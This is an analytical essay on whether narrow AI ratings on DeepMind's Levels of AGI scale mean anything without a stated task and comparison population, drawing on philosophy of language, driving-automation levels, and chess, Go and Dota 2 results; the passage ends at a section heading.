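# Can a narrow AI system be rated without naming its task? Chess engines, spell checkers and control systems on one scale

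## The rating scale for narrow systems and the objection to it

A narrow AI system is a program built for one clearly scoped task or a small set of tasks, such as playing chess or correcting spelling. A general system performs a wide range of tasks and can also learn new ones. The usual example is the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People often describe both kinds of system by comparing them with humans, saying that a program plays "at expert level" or has become "superhuman". Some researchers have tried to turn such phrases into a scale with fixed thresholds, and the best-known attempt comes from Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind.

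In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) designed a scale to track progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define roughly as an AI system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. To fill in the scale, they also gave several narrow systems levels for their performance. A level given to a narrow system in this way is a narrow rating. Grammarly, a grammar checker, is two levels below Stockfish, a chess engine, and it isn't obvious what that gap measures.

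### Two axes and six levels

The scale is a table with two axes. Performance, or depth, is how a system "compares to human-level performance for a given task", and it has six levels, numbered 0 to 5. Generality, or breadth, is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a chosen level of performance. It has only two values, narrow and general, which *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) replaces with graded degrees.

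| Level | Threshold | Narrow systems given as examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software; compilers |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based programs such as SHRDLU |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant; IBM's Watson; detectors of abusive comments; language models on some tasks |
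| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly; the image generators Imagen and DALL-E 2 |
| 4: Exceptional (formerly Virtuoso) | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue; AlphaGo |
| 5: Superhuman | better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold; AlphaZero; Stockfish |

Level 4 has had two names. Morris and her co-authors called it "Virtuoso" when they first posted the paper in November 2023 and when they presented it at a machine learning conference in 2024. Version 5, from September 2025, renamed it "Exceptional" but kept the threshold. Both names are still in use. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as "Virtuoso Narrow AI", while *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria for AI agents, lists the same 99th-percentile threshold under "Exceptional". Version 5 did not update the ratings of ChatGPT and similar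 models, which still describe them as of September 2023.

Level 0, the top row, is for things that are not AI, regardless of how well they perform. A calculator is at Level 0 even though it multiplies faster and more accurately than any person. From Level 1 upwards, the rows rank performance, but the comparison group changes: an unskilled human at Level 1, skilled adults at Levels 2 to 4, and all of humanity at Level 5.

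The word "level" also means something slightly different in each column. A general system gets a level by reaching it on most tasks, so a "Competent AGI" may be Expert or Superhuman at some of them. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes this minimum as a floor, with spikes of higher ability above it. A narrow system usually has just one task, and its level is how well it performs that task.

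Some of these placements are easy to interpret. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is at Level 4, and Stockfish, a free chess program much stronger than any human player, is at Level 5. Both play chess, so the higher level means that Stockfish is further ahead of the same people at the same game. Other placements are less firm. The table puts AlphaGo at Level 4, but *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a DeepMind report on what might follow AGI, cites it as superhuman in a single domain, which would make it Level 5. Two of the report's authors also helped write the original scale. The difference may be no more than loose wording, but nobody has published the test that would decide between the two levels.

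### Percentiles and the people behind them

Three of the six thresholds are percentiles. A system's percentile is the share of a group of people, called the reference population, that it matches or beats. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a later DeepMind framework, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) describe giving a sample of people the same tasks under the same conditions as the system, then calculating the percentage of them that the system outperforms.

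Who the program is compared with can greatly change its rating. Suppose 200 people take a proofreading test and a program does at least as well as 180 of them. It is at the 90th percentile, which makes it Expert. If the 100 weakest proofreaders are left out, the program matches or beats 80 of the remaining 100, so it drops to the 80th percentile and is rated Competent, even though neither the program nor the test has changed.

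For levels above Emerging, Morris and colleagues define percentiles relative to a sample of adults who have the relevant skill. In their example, English writing, the sample would include only adults who are literate and fluent in English. This rule excludes people who could not attempt the task at all, but it doesn't specify how much skill a person needs to be included.

Other papers from the same laboratory use different comparison groups. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. This suits their aim of profiling broad faculties such as memory and attention, which everybody has to some degree. Morris, Altman and colleagues consider both a representative sample of adults and a sample of experts. Their worked example uses both, comparing the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro with experts in mathematics and with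 people in general on visual puzzles. These choices are all reasonable, but they mean that "the 90th percentile" has no fixed meaning unless the comparison group is stated.

### What the scale's authors leave open

Morris and colleagues call their assignment of example systems to cells in the table "approximate", and they write that unambiguous classification will require a standardised benchmark, meaning an agreed set of test tasks. They do not supply one, because they consider the work immensely complex and think it should include people from many organisations and disciplines. They say a good benchmark would cover a broad range of mental tasks that people value in real life, and would be "living", meaning that testers could keep adding tasks.

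Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* points out that the paper doesn't specify which tasks to use to evaluate a system, how many tasks separate a narrow system from a general one, or how to establish benchmarks of human skill. Morris told the magazine that determining the right tasks for comparing machines with people remains "an active area of research".

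The paper also cautions that a system that reaches a level on a benchmark may fall short of it in ordinary use, for instance because people find its interface hard to use. It leaves open whether the people in the comparison may use tools, including AI tools. For a self-driving car, it leans towards allowing them, since the informative comparison is with the driver the car would replace, who has modern safety aids.

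Most of what the authors mark as unfinished, though, belongs to the generality axis. They ask which tasks make up generality, what proportion of them a system must master, and whether some are compulsory. The objection to narrow ratings concerns the performance axis, where the authors regard at least the percentile ranges as settled. A long list of tasks for testing AGI would not by itself determine which task Grammarly's "Expert" rating refers to.

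### The objection

The complaint is older than the scale. *What can the brain teach us about building artificial intelligence?* (2019) already called "human-level performance" meaningless as a yardstick for progress towards AGI. Since then writers have raised different parts of it, mostly in disputes about general systems. Applied to narrow ratings, the argument has four premises:

1. A percentile relates three things: a system, a task and a population of people.
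2. A level on its own, such as "Expert Narrow AI", names neither the task nor the population.
3. The level a system receives changes with how the task is drawn.
4. The level also changes with who practises the task and with how many people do.

Under the scale's own definitions, performance is "for a given task" and percentiles refer to adults with the skill, so a percentile needs both a task and a population. The table shows that a level on its own leaves out both. Its narrow cells mostly hold product names, and the reader supplies the task from knowing what the product does. This is easy for Stockfish but harder for Siri, which sets timers, takes dictation and answers questions about the weather. The table does not specify which of these Siri does as well as the median skilled adult.

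A program's rating can depend on how its task is defined, as an example in the 2019 paper shows. DeepMind's deep Q-network, a program that learned to play Atari video games, had reached "human level" at Breakout, a game in which the player knocks out bricks with a bouncing ball. The paper reports that a change as slight as altering the screen's brightness badly damaged the program's play but didn't affect human players. The program is therefore at human level if the task is Breakout at its original brightness, but not if the task is Breakout at any brightness a person could play at.

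Morris and colleagues' own ratings contain a similar case. They rate the language models of 2023 Competent at writing short essays but only Emerging at tasks that depend on getting facts right. A short essay about the causes of a war is both kinds of task, so a model rated Competent for its prose may well be rated only Emerging if every factual claim must also be correct.

Someone has to decide where a task's boundaries lie, and often it is the party making a claim about the system. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper about how to adjudicate claims of AGI, calls performance-based definitions unstable because the set of tasks "can be enlarged or narrowed after the fact". According to the paper, if a company picks the benchmark on which its own system does well, that raises a concern about who controls the certificate but is not evidence that the result is false.

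*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human" is too ill-defined a class to compare anything with, because people differ so much in education, culture and access to tools. It concludes that "human-level intelligence" is a sociological comparison and cannot serve as a definition. Genewein and colleagues add that the human threshold is "a moving target", because people become more capable with better technology and textbooks. A program could therefore drop a level on the scale over twenty years without getting any worse.

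The number of people who practise a task also matters. If there are fewer than a hundred, a system can match or beat 99 per cent of them only by matching or beating them all. For such a task, the only difference between Level 4 and Level 5 is whether the system equals the best practitioner or surpasses them.

### Two conclusions that are easy to confuse

The weaker conclusion is that a narrow rating without a task is incomplete, like an "A" on a school report with no subject beside it. The grade may be accurate, but nobody can use it without knowing the subject. On this view, the solution is to add the missing parts. Grammarly's entry would become something like "Expert at correcting spelling and grammar in English prose, compared with literate and fluent adults", perhaps with a note on how the errors were counted.

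The stronger conclusion is that narrow ratings cannot be compared across tasks even when each rating names its task. In the school example, this means that an A in Latin and an A in chemistry are not the same amount of anything. Two items are commensurable if they fit on one scale where "more" means the same for both. If the stronger conclusion holds, the full entries for Grammarly and Stockfish could both be correct, but placing Grammarly "two levels below" Stockfish would add no information to the two entries. Deep Blue and Stockfish could still be compared, since both play chess.

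The weaker conclusion requires little more than the observation that a percentile has three parts and a bare level shows only one of them. The stronger conclusion applies even to a rating that leaves nothing out, so its defenders must also show that standing among practitioners is not the same quantity from one task to the next. They could argue, for instance, that the practitioners of one task are a far more select group than those of another, or that one task leaves much less room to be better than a good human. Someone who disagrees can answer that a percentile is a share of people, and that nine in ten is the same share whatever the task.

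Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) make versions of both complaints in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, but still want a common scale. They write that "human-level" claims depend on the benchmark and on the sample of people, which is close to the weaker conclusion. They also write that comparisons between AI and humans lack commensurability, which sounds like the stronger one. But they treat this as a fault in current practice and try to fix it. They estimate how much of the world's population would succeed at each test question, then place AI systems on scales built from those estimates.

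## Whether a rating that names no task is meaningless or only incomplete

The 2019 paper calls "human-level performance" "meaningless", which is a stronger charge than "incomplete". Anyone who knows the missing part can finish an incomplete statement, which is not possible with a meaningless one. Philosophers and linguists have long studied ordinary words that behave like "expert", and their work helps to decide whether "Grammarly is Expert" is meaningless or only incomplete.

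### Words that need a noun

The philosopher Peter Geach divided adjectives into two logical kinds in *Good and Evil* (1956). "Red" is predicative, because "this is a red book" splits into "this is a book" and "this is red". "Big" is attributive, because "this is a big flea" does not split into "this is a flea" and "this is big". If it did, a big flea would be a big animal, since every flea is an animal.

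Geach argued that "good" and "bad" are always attributive, meaning that "there is only being a good or bad so-and-so". He tested this by comparing "good" with "red". If one observer sees that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes sees that it is a car, they can combine their reports and conclude that it is a red car. They could never learn that it is a good car by combining one report that it is good with another that it is a car.

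"Expert" works like "good" here. If one tester reports that a program is expert and another reports that it translates from French, the testers can't conclude from the two reports that it is an expert translator, since the first may have been testing it as a spell checker.

The scale's full label, "Expert Narrow AI", does contain a noun, but some nouns are too empty to make a rating meaningful. Geach thought this of "thing" and "event". He considered it senseless to ask whether Caesar's murder was a good or bad event, although it was a bad thing to happen to a living organism and a good fate for a man who wanted people to worship him. "Narrow AI" is a little more informative than "thing" because it implies that the program has a clearly scoped task, but it doesn't identify that task.

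### The surgeon who plays the violin

Linguists found the same pattern in words for ability. Partee (2007), in *Compositionality and coercion in semantics*, gives the standard example of Francis, a skilful surgeon who is also a violinist. It does not follow that Francis is a skilful violinist. The same inference is valid with an adjective like "Ukrainian", so a Ukrainian singer who also dances is a Ukrainian dancer.

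A theory from the late 1960s, which Hans Kamp sets out in *Two theories about adjectives* (1975), explains the difference by treating an adjective as a function. The function takes the meaning of a noun and returns the meaning of the longer phrase, so "clever" turns the meaning of "poodle" into that of "clever poodle". On this theory, a sentence like "Fido is clever" is an abbreviation, and the listener has to restore the noun.

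De Groote and Bernard, in *Perspective on individuals* (2025), offer a newer account in which "John is a graceful singer" describes John as a singer, which they call a perspective on John. John as a dancer is another perspective, and it may be a clumsy one. They add that even if every singer danced and every dancer sang, the graceful singers might not be the graceful dancers. Likewise, if every grammar checker on the market also translated, the expert grammar checkers need not be expert translators.

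A percentile requires both a task and a comparison group of people. In English, an "as" phrase gives the task and a "for" phrase gives the group, and changing either can make a true sentence false. Partee, following the linguist Muffy Siegel, observes that "skilful" goes with "as", in phrases like "skilful as a surgeon", while "tall" goes with "for", in phrases like "tall for an East coast mountain". Some adjectives accept both, as in her example "very good as a diagnostician for someone with so little experience".

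### A relation with four places

It helps to add a fourth item to the system, task and population of the first premise: the conditions, such as the time limit, the tools allowed and who operates the system. A complete task specification would also cover the conditions, along with the inputs, permitted outputs, scoring rule and mix of cases. The conditions are listed separately here because people often name a task and forget to state them.

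Let q(s, t, H, c) be the percentage of people in the reference population H that system s matches or beats at task t under conditions c. The Expert level then has this definition:

s is Expert at t, relative to H and under c, if 90 ≤ q(s, t, H, c) < 99.

"Grammarly is Expert" specifies the system, s, and the word "Expert" gives the numbers 90 and 99. But the sentence doesn't name a task, and without knowing the relevant skill, we can't identify the skilled adults who make up H. The rating therefore leaves both the task and the population unspecified.

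Taken literally, a rating such as "superhuman" that names no task is neither true nor false, just as "7 is greater than" is neither. Adding "at some task" or "at every task" doesn't make the rating useful, because nearly all software is superhuman at some task, such as counting the words in a long book, and no narrow system is superhuman at every task. Stockfish, for example, can't spell. Anyone who uses such a rating to convey information must therefore have a particular task in mind.

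Conditions such as the user's skill can also change a rating, even when the program and task stay the same. Morris and colleagues suggest that the image generator DALL-E 2 may drop from Expert to Competent in practice because most users find it too hard to write prompts that produce its best images.

"Levels of AGI" rates DALL-E 2 as "Expert" because it makes better images than most people can draw. This changes the comparison group, since the threshold for Expert refers to skilled adults. A program could draw better than most people and still be worse than most illustrators.

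### When the system's name supplies the task

The best reply to all this is that nobody is confused. Anyone who knows what Stockfish is understands "Stockfish is superhuman" to mean that it is superhuman at chess.

Geach's own account supports this reply. He accepted sentences of the form "A is good" when A is a proper name, because he thought using a name always presupposes some noun. In his example, someone who overhears a conversation about "Seggie" can't follow it without knowing whether Seggie is a man, a Highland stream, a village or a dog. If Seggie is a man, "Seggie is good" means he is a good man, unless the context makes it mean he is a good deer-stalker.

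The reply works for Stockfish and for AlphaFold, whose single job is to predict a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. Even then, the name indicates only the main task. People also use chess programs as training partners, and a program that beats every grandmaster may be a poor teacher. Still, a reader who assumes that Stockfish's rating is about playing chess will be right.

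One test for other entries is whether two people who know the product well would write down the same task. For Siri, which has several jobs, they probably wouldn't. The table's label for it, "Smart Speakers", is a kind of device, and playing sound is presumably not what earned the rating. If the two people picked different jobs, they would compare Siri with different groups of skilled adults and might well arrive at different levels.

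The name "Watson" may even suggest the wrong task. IBM's program defeated two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and IBM later sold a range of business products under the same name. A reader who remembers the quiz would assume the task is answering quiz questions. But the table puts Watson at Level 2, which starts at the median skilled adult, and that seems low for a program that beat two of the show's best players. Morris and colleagues may have meant something else by "Watson", but the entry gives only the product's name and its maker.

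The reply is weakest for language models, whose names suggest no particular task. Morris and colleagues do limit this entry by task, rating the models Competent only "for a subset of tasks", so ChatGPT can also be rated Emerging in the general column without contradiction. But the entry's two examples, short essays and simple coding, don't define the subset, so a reader can't tell whether it includes summarising a report.

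### How the levels of driving automation handle conditions

Morris and colleagues cite the levels of driving automation as a precedent for their own scale. SAE International, an association of engineers, defines these levels in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), often called J3016. The 2021 edition is still current, although the equivalent ISO/SAE text is due for revision.

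The six levels describe how a person and a system share the work of driving. Level 0 has no sustained automation. At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both while the driver watches the road and corrects mistakes. At Level 3 the system does all the driving, but a person must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system doesn't need that person because it can handle its own failures, for instance by pulling onto the shoulder. A Level 5 system does the same, with no built-in limits on where and when it can drive.

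Those limits make up the operational design domain, the conditions for which the manufacturer designed a system or feature. They can include road type, weather, area, time of day and speed. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that drives only within a particular military base, in daylight and at no more than 25 miles per hour. Another is a truck that collects parts from a sea port by day and takes them along a set route to a distribution centre 30 miles away.

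SAE International says that an accurate description of any feature from Level 1 to Level 4 needs both a level and an operational design domain, a combination it calls a "usage specification". At Level 5 the domain is fixed as all the places and road conditions in which a typically skilled person could reasonably drive.

Airport shuttles show why the domain matters. Some have run at Level 4 for decades, on fixed courses with barriers that keep other traffic out. A Level 3 feature that drives on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, is much harder to build, though someone who saw only the levels would probably guess the opposite.

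The levels also apply to features rather than to whole cars. One car may have Level 1 cruise control, a Level 3 feature for traffic jams and Level 4 valet parking, and its level at any moment depends on which feature is in use. Siri could similarly have a separate rating for each job.

The precedent applies only in part, because every system on SAE International's scale does the same task, driving. The task is therefore already known, and the operational design domain specifies the conditions. DeepMind's scale includes chess, protein structures and spoken commands, so its entries need to name a task as well.

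SAE International also calls its levels "nominal, rather than ordinal", which means that the numbers are labels, like blood groups, and do not rank systems by merit or sophistication. The manufacturer normally assigns a level based on what the feature is meant to do, not on test results, so a Level 5 feature that fails on one particular road does not automatically drop to Level 4.

Calling the levels "nominal" slightly overstates the case, because the same document refers to "higher levels of driving automation" and a "step-wise progression", and the person has less to do as the numbers rise from 0 to 4. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) points out that in practice people treat the levels as a ranking anyway, and cites an earlier criticism by Stayton and Stilgoe that the levels imply more automation is inherently better. People can leave out the conditions even when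 a scale has a place for them.

DeepMind's levels are a ranking by design, since the 99th percentile is above the 90th for any given task and population. Morris and colleagues expect a car at SAE Level 5 to be at Level 4 or 5 on their scale, but SAE International's definition doesn't guarantee this. A car that could go anywhere a typical driver can, but drove only as well as the median driver, would fit the definition and be only Competent on DeepMind's scale.

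### Why "incomplete" is the better word

Geach also discussed someone who hears the phrase "good hygrometer" without knowing that hygrometers measure humidity. He thought this person doesn't really know what the phrase means, but does know how to find out. He compared the phrase to "the square of the number of the people in Sark", a small island in the English Channel. Someone who doesn't know how many people live there can't give the answer, but can calculate it once they learn the number. "Square of" has a single meaning, even though squaring doubles 2 and triples 3.

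"Expert" works in much the same way. It contributes a fixed rule, which a tester can apply once the task, the population and the conditions are clear. "Siri is Competent" specifies none of these, so nobody can check it or rely on it as it stands. It is incomplete rather than meaningless, because adding the missing details would make it testable. For example, a tester could find out whether Siri is "Competent at transcribing dictated English in a quiet room, compared with trained typists". The logic of "expert" does not show whether a Competent rating for dictation would be worth as much as one for some other task.

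## How one task is told apart from another

"Chess" and "dictation" are only rough names for tasks, and a tester needs the full task specification to check a rating. In chess, the input is a position and the moves that led to it, and the permitted outputs are the legal moves. A win usually scores one point and a draw half a point. The conditions include the clock, the hardware and any help the players may use. The opponents and starting positions make up the mix of cases.

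### One change at a time

The time limit alone can determine which chess player is better. In August 1994 a program called ChessGenius, running on a desktop computer, eliminated Garry Kasparov from a tournament in which each player had 25 minutes per game. Eighteen months later Deep Blue, on far faster hardware, lost a six-game match to him at the slow pace used in championships. ChessGenius needed only a win and a draw, which is weak evidence, but a tester in 1996 could reasonably have rated computers higher at fast chess than at slow chess. The International Chess Federation gives players separate ratings for standard, rapid and blitz games. Deciding whether these are one task or three is called task individuation.

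Hardware matters because a faster computer can examine more positions before it has to move. Researchers have measured this well for the board game Go. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, which researchers count in "visits" per move. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimated that KataGo with no search was about as strong as a top-100 European player. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) put the threshold for superhuman play by a later version at 64 visits. KataGo can therefore be at Level 5 or below it, depending on how much it searches.

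Changing the starting position can reverse a result. If Stockfish starts with only its king and its opponent has a king and a queen, any club player will win. Allowing help can also remove Stockfish's advantage, since a person with a second copy of Stockfish can play its moves and do about as well. Morris and colleagues do not specify whether their comparison allows such help. If it does, Stockfish no longer "outperforms 100% of humans".

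Some changes to a task make it a different task for a program but not for a person. Davis's *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence* gives the example of a Go board with 20 lines each way instead of 19. A beginner would probably play the whole game without noticing, but the champion programs Davis had in mind were built for exactly 361 points and could not play well on any other board.

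### Dota 2 with seventeen heroes

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five each defend a base and try to destroy the other's. Each player controls a "hero" with its own abilities, chosen from a long list before the game starts. On 13 April 2019 OpenAI Five, a system built by the company OpenAI, beat the reigning world champions, Team OG, by two games to none.

OpenAI Five played Team OG at a slightly different version of Dota 2 from the one at which the team had become champions. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) explain in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the system supported only 17 of the 117 heroes. They also removed some items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written scripts, not the trained network, decided the order in which to buy items. The network received the state of the game as data, all at once, whereas a human has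 to click around the screen to find some of the same information. Berner and colleagues did not think this difference significantly biased the comparison.

Restricting the heroes removes nearly all the possible line-ups. With 17 heroes there are about 4.9 million ways to give each team five different ones. With 117 there are about 22 quadrillion, or 4.6 billion times as many. The practical difference is smaller than this ratio suggests, because much of what a player learns with one hero is useful with another. But the match provided no evidence about the other 100 heroes. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which describes a later system for the same type of game, calls the small hero pool the major limitation of OpenAI Five.

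Berner and colleagues also let the public play against the system for four days to see whether creative opponents could find a weakness. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games. Twenty-nine teams beat it, winning a total of 42 games. The system's 7,215 wins include 3,140 games that the human side abandoned, often because it was losing. Without those games, the win rate is still 99.0%.

These results support a very high rating for OpenAI Five at Dota 2 with 17 heroes. It should have no rating for the full game because it could not play most of the heroes. A reader who knows Dota 2 would take "superhuman at Dota 2" to mean the full game.

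### Go programs and opponents who study them

A specification also has to state which opponents count. Wang and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo by playing it repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo, whose network it could query to predict KataGo's replies. Training the program took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and the program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

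The attacker beats KataGo by getting it to form a ring of stones, which KataGo fails to defend before the attacker can capture the whole group. Yet the attacker loses to most amateurs, while KataGo beats professionals, so no single number for "strength at Go" can represent all three results.

Another attack depended on the scoring rule. When both players pass, the game ends and the points are counted. The attacker left a few hopeless stones inside KataGo's territory, and KataGo passed too early. Human players would normally agree that such stones were dead and remove them. Under the computer rules used in KataGo's training, the stones stayed and KataGo got no points for that territory. This attack won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search.

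KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to its training, and Tseng and colleagues tested whether this and other defences worked. They also put KataGo through nine rounds of training against attackers that were retrained after each round. The table combines their results with those of Wang and colleagues.

| Version of KataGo | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
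|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, no defence | ring | 10 million | 72% |
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | "gift", a new trick that wins back a dead group | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | new ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, trained on more positions | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| after nine rounds of defence | ring, by the final attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
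| after nine rounds of defence | ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

The defences stopped the original attack, but Tseng and colleagues found that every defended version, including one with a different type of neural network, lost to newly trained attackers. At high search, these new attackers won less often than the original one had. The attacker in the last row needed less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program it was beating.

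The ring attack matters in ordinary Go, even though no human opponent gets to play a frozen copy of a champion for months while seeing how it evaluates moves. Human experts learned the attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs consistently, without a computer's help. If "all humans" includes people who know the attack, the KataGo of 2022 did not outperform all humans. A tester can defend a rating that includes such opponents or one that leaves them out, but has to state which it is.

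The problem also affects AlphaZero, which is at Level 5 on DeepMind's scale. Wang and colleagues report that another team attacked a replica of AlphaZero at Go. That team's attacker won 90% of games when the replica had no search and 65% when it had 800 visits, a setting at which the replica was at least as strong as a top-200 professional.

### The task at which every program is unbeatable

So far every task has been something that people would recognise as a version of chess, Go or Dota 2. If a task can be anything at all, ratings become worthless. Take any program p that always gives the same output for the same input, and define a task as follows: given an input x, produce exactly what p produces. The score for an answer y is

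S(x, y) = 1 if y = p(x), and 0 otherwise.

The program p scores 1 on every case, so it reaches the task's ceiling, the best performance that the task allows. A person can at most equal it, and nobody will if p's answer depends on millions of steps of arithmetic and the time limit is one second. A chess program that picks its moves by a scrambled calculation would lose to a beginner, but both it and a broken spell checker would be superhuman at this task.

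This is a form of gerrymandering, the practice of drawing electoral districts to suit one party. Nobody would be likely to publish a rating for such an absurd task, but a tester can get much the same effect by choosing the mix of cases after seeing the results. Suppose a radiologist reads 100 X-rays and gets 90 right, while a program gets only 60 right, including 5 of the 10 that the radiologist missed. On those 5 X-rays, the program scores 100% and the radiologist scores zero. A tester who disliked the program could reverse those scores by choosing the 35 X-rays that only the radiologist got right. If the 5 X-rays share some feature, such as coming from one brand of scanner, the selection may look like a natural task.

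A better account of what it means to have an ability might rule these cases out. Harding and Sharadin (2024) offer one, developed mainly for language models, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* Roughly, a model can do something if there are conditions under which it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as aimed at doing it. In ordinary words, it would succeed if it tried, although they don't assume that models literally try.

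They also give a test for "trying". Suppose someone tells a language model to answer 57 to every question and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The answer 57 is correct, but it is not evidence that the model can add. If the model is adding, changing 23 to 24 should change its answer, and replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should not. A model that is only repeating 57 fails the first check.

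Harding and Sharadin use this test to exclude gerrymandered conditions, such as a prompt that already contains the answer. This matters because they think a fair comparison gives each model the conditions that suit it best. But the test does not exclude gerrymandered tasks. If the task is to reproduce p's output, the relevant changes to the input are just those that change what p produces, so p always passes. Their account can determine whether a model has an ability only after someone has chosen the ability and a way of testing it.

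### Two older problems of the same form

Philosophers have met this difficulty in the theory of knowledge. Reliabilism holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that mostly leads to true beliefs. *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman, 1998) gives the example of Smith, who looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe that there is a maple tree nearby. The process that produced her belief can be classed as a visual process, as judging trees by the shape of their leaves, or as classifying a tree behind a solid obstruction (the window). These types differ greatly in reliability, so without a rule for which type counts, reliabilism does not determine whether Smith's belief is justified.

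Choosing the narrowest type of process does not help. In another of Conee and Feldman's examples, Jones believes that the magic number for elms is nine. He counts the notches on a leaf, divides by six, gets nine and concludes that the tree is an elm. Only elms have leaves with exactly that edge, so a process defined narrowly as seeing that edge and concluding that the tree is an elm is always right. Jones's reasoning then counts as perfectly reliable even though it makes no sense. In the same way, a bad program counts as perfect if its task is defined as producing the output it produces.

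Conee and Feldman require any solution to be principled, which rules out picking a type case by case to get the desired answer. They compare this to saying a horse won because it was "the suitable type" of horse, then looking at the winners to decide which type is suitable. The same objection applies to the tester who chose the 5 X-rays.

Smith's belief is either justified or not, at least in clear cases, so a reliabilist must find the one type that settles the question. A tester, by contrast, can publish several ratings for the same program, one for fast chess and one for slow chess, and all of them can be true. The problem returns only when someone wants a single verdict with no task attached, as in the cells of DeepMind's table. The philosopher Michael Bishop argues that some version of the reliabilist's problem affects every plausible theory of justification. Conee (2013) disputes this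 in *The specificity of the generality problem*. According to a topic summary on PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, it is still an open question whether the problem has a satisfactory solution.

The reference class problem concerns probability. Suppose an insurer wants to estimate how likely a 40-year-old woman who smokes and cycles to work is to reach 80. The proportion who reach 80 differs among women, smokers and cyclists, and she belongs to all three groups, so the estimate depends on which group the insurer uses. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, notes that people usually treat this as a problem only for the view that probabilities are frequencies. He argues that versions of the other main interpretations also have it, including the view that probabilities are degrees of belief.

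Anyone who uses a rating to predict how a program will do on a particular job has to choose which class of jobs to count it in. For example, a doctor with a Scottish accent wants to dictate notes in a noisy ward. The dictation program may have one accuracy for dictation in general, another for Scottish speakers and another for noisy rooms. There may be no test results for the class that fits her best, Scottish doctors on that ward.

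But she can often run the trial herself, by dictating for an hour and counting the mistakes. The insurer can't, because the woman in its example has only one life. A seller with thousands of customers is also in a better position. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can greatly reduce the problem across many predictions made together, though they can't solve it for one individual.

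### Four ways to limit tasks

The simplest limit is to use tasks as existing institutions define them. Chess federations wrote their rules for people, mostly before computers could play well, so nobody can suspect them of designing the game around Stockfish. The rules also set the time limits, legal moves and scoring. But most kinds of work have no such body, and even detailed rules leave gaps for machines, as the laws of chess do by not specifying how fast a computer may be. Institutions also change their games. Valve regularly updates Dota 2, and OpenAI had to move its system to a new version eight days before the match with Team OG.

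Morris and colleagues prefer tasks that people value for economic, social or artistic reasons. This excludes the broken spell checker, since nobody wants its output for its own sake, but allows the unusual case in which copying a program's output is useful. For example, a company replacing an old payroll system may well pay for new software that gives exactly the same results, including the mistakes. But what people value does not settle where one task ends and another begins, because they enjoy both fast and slow chess and want Dota 2 teams to be good with 17 heroes as well as with 117.

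A psychologist might instead group tasks by the abilities they require. Burnell and colleagues take this approach for general systems, starting from a taxonomy of human cognition. It could show that two tests with different names measure the same thing. It is less promising for narrow systems, because programs often have only some of the abilities that go together in people. A person who translates well into French can also answer questions in French, but Davis points out that a translation program may be unable to do so. Any amateur Go player who can see that a group of stones is surrounded can also see it when the group forms a ring, but the Go program KataGo could not. It is also unclear how finely to divide abilities. Conee and Feldman make this objection to a similar proposal about beliefs. They argue that recognising a maple by its leaf exercises a narrow skill with maples, a broader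 one with trees and a still broader one with shapes, all equally real.

The user's purpose specifies a task most completely. Harding and Sharadin describe a model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. If its users will mostly give it reviews of romantic comedies, a good test should contain a high proportion of those. They accept that an ability can therefore belong to one setting only. Their example is Kevin, who has memorised a set of vases and knows which are forgeries. He can't detect forgeries in general, but an auctioneer who handles only those vases could sensibly employ him. The drawback is that every user may need a separate rating, because a rating for one auction house is little use to another.

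For a narrow rating, purpose seems the best starting point for defining the task, with an institution's rules used wherever they fit that purpose. Neither will produce a single correct list of tasks, but they can prevent the worst abuses if the tester writes down the specification before seeing any results and someone other than the program's maker has a reason to care about the task. A rating for "X-rays from this brand of scanner" is then acceptable if a hospital that owns the scanner asked for it.

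### A law that must draw the line

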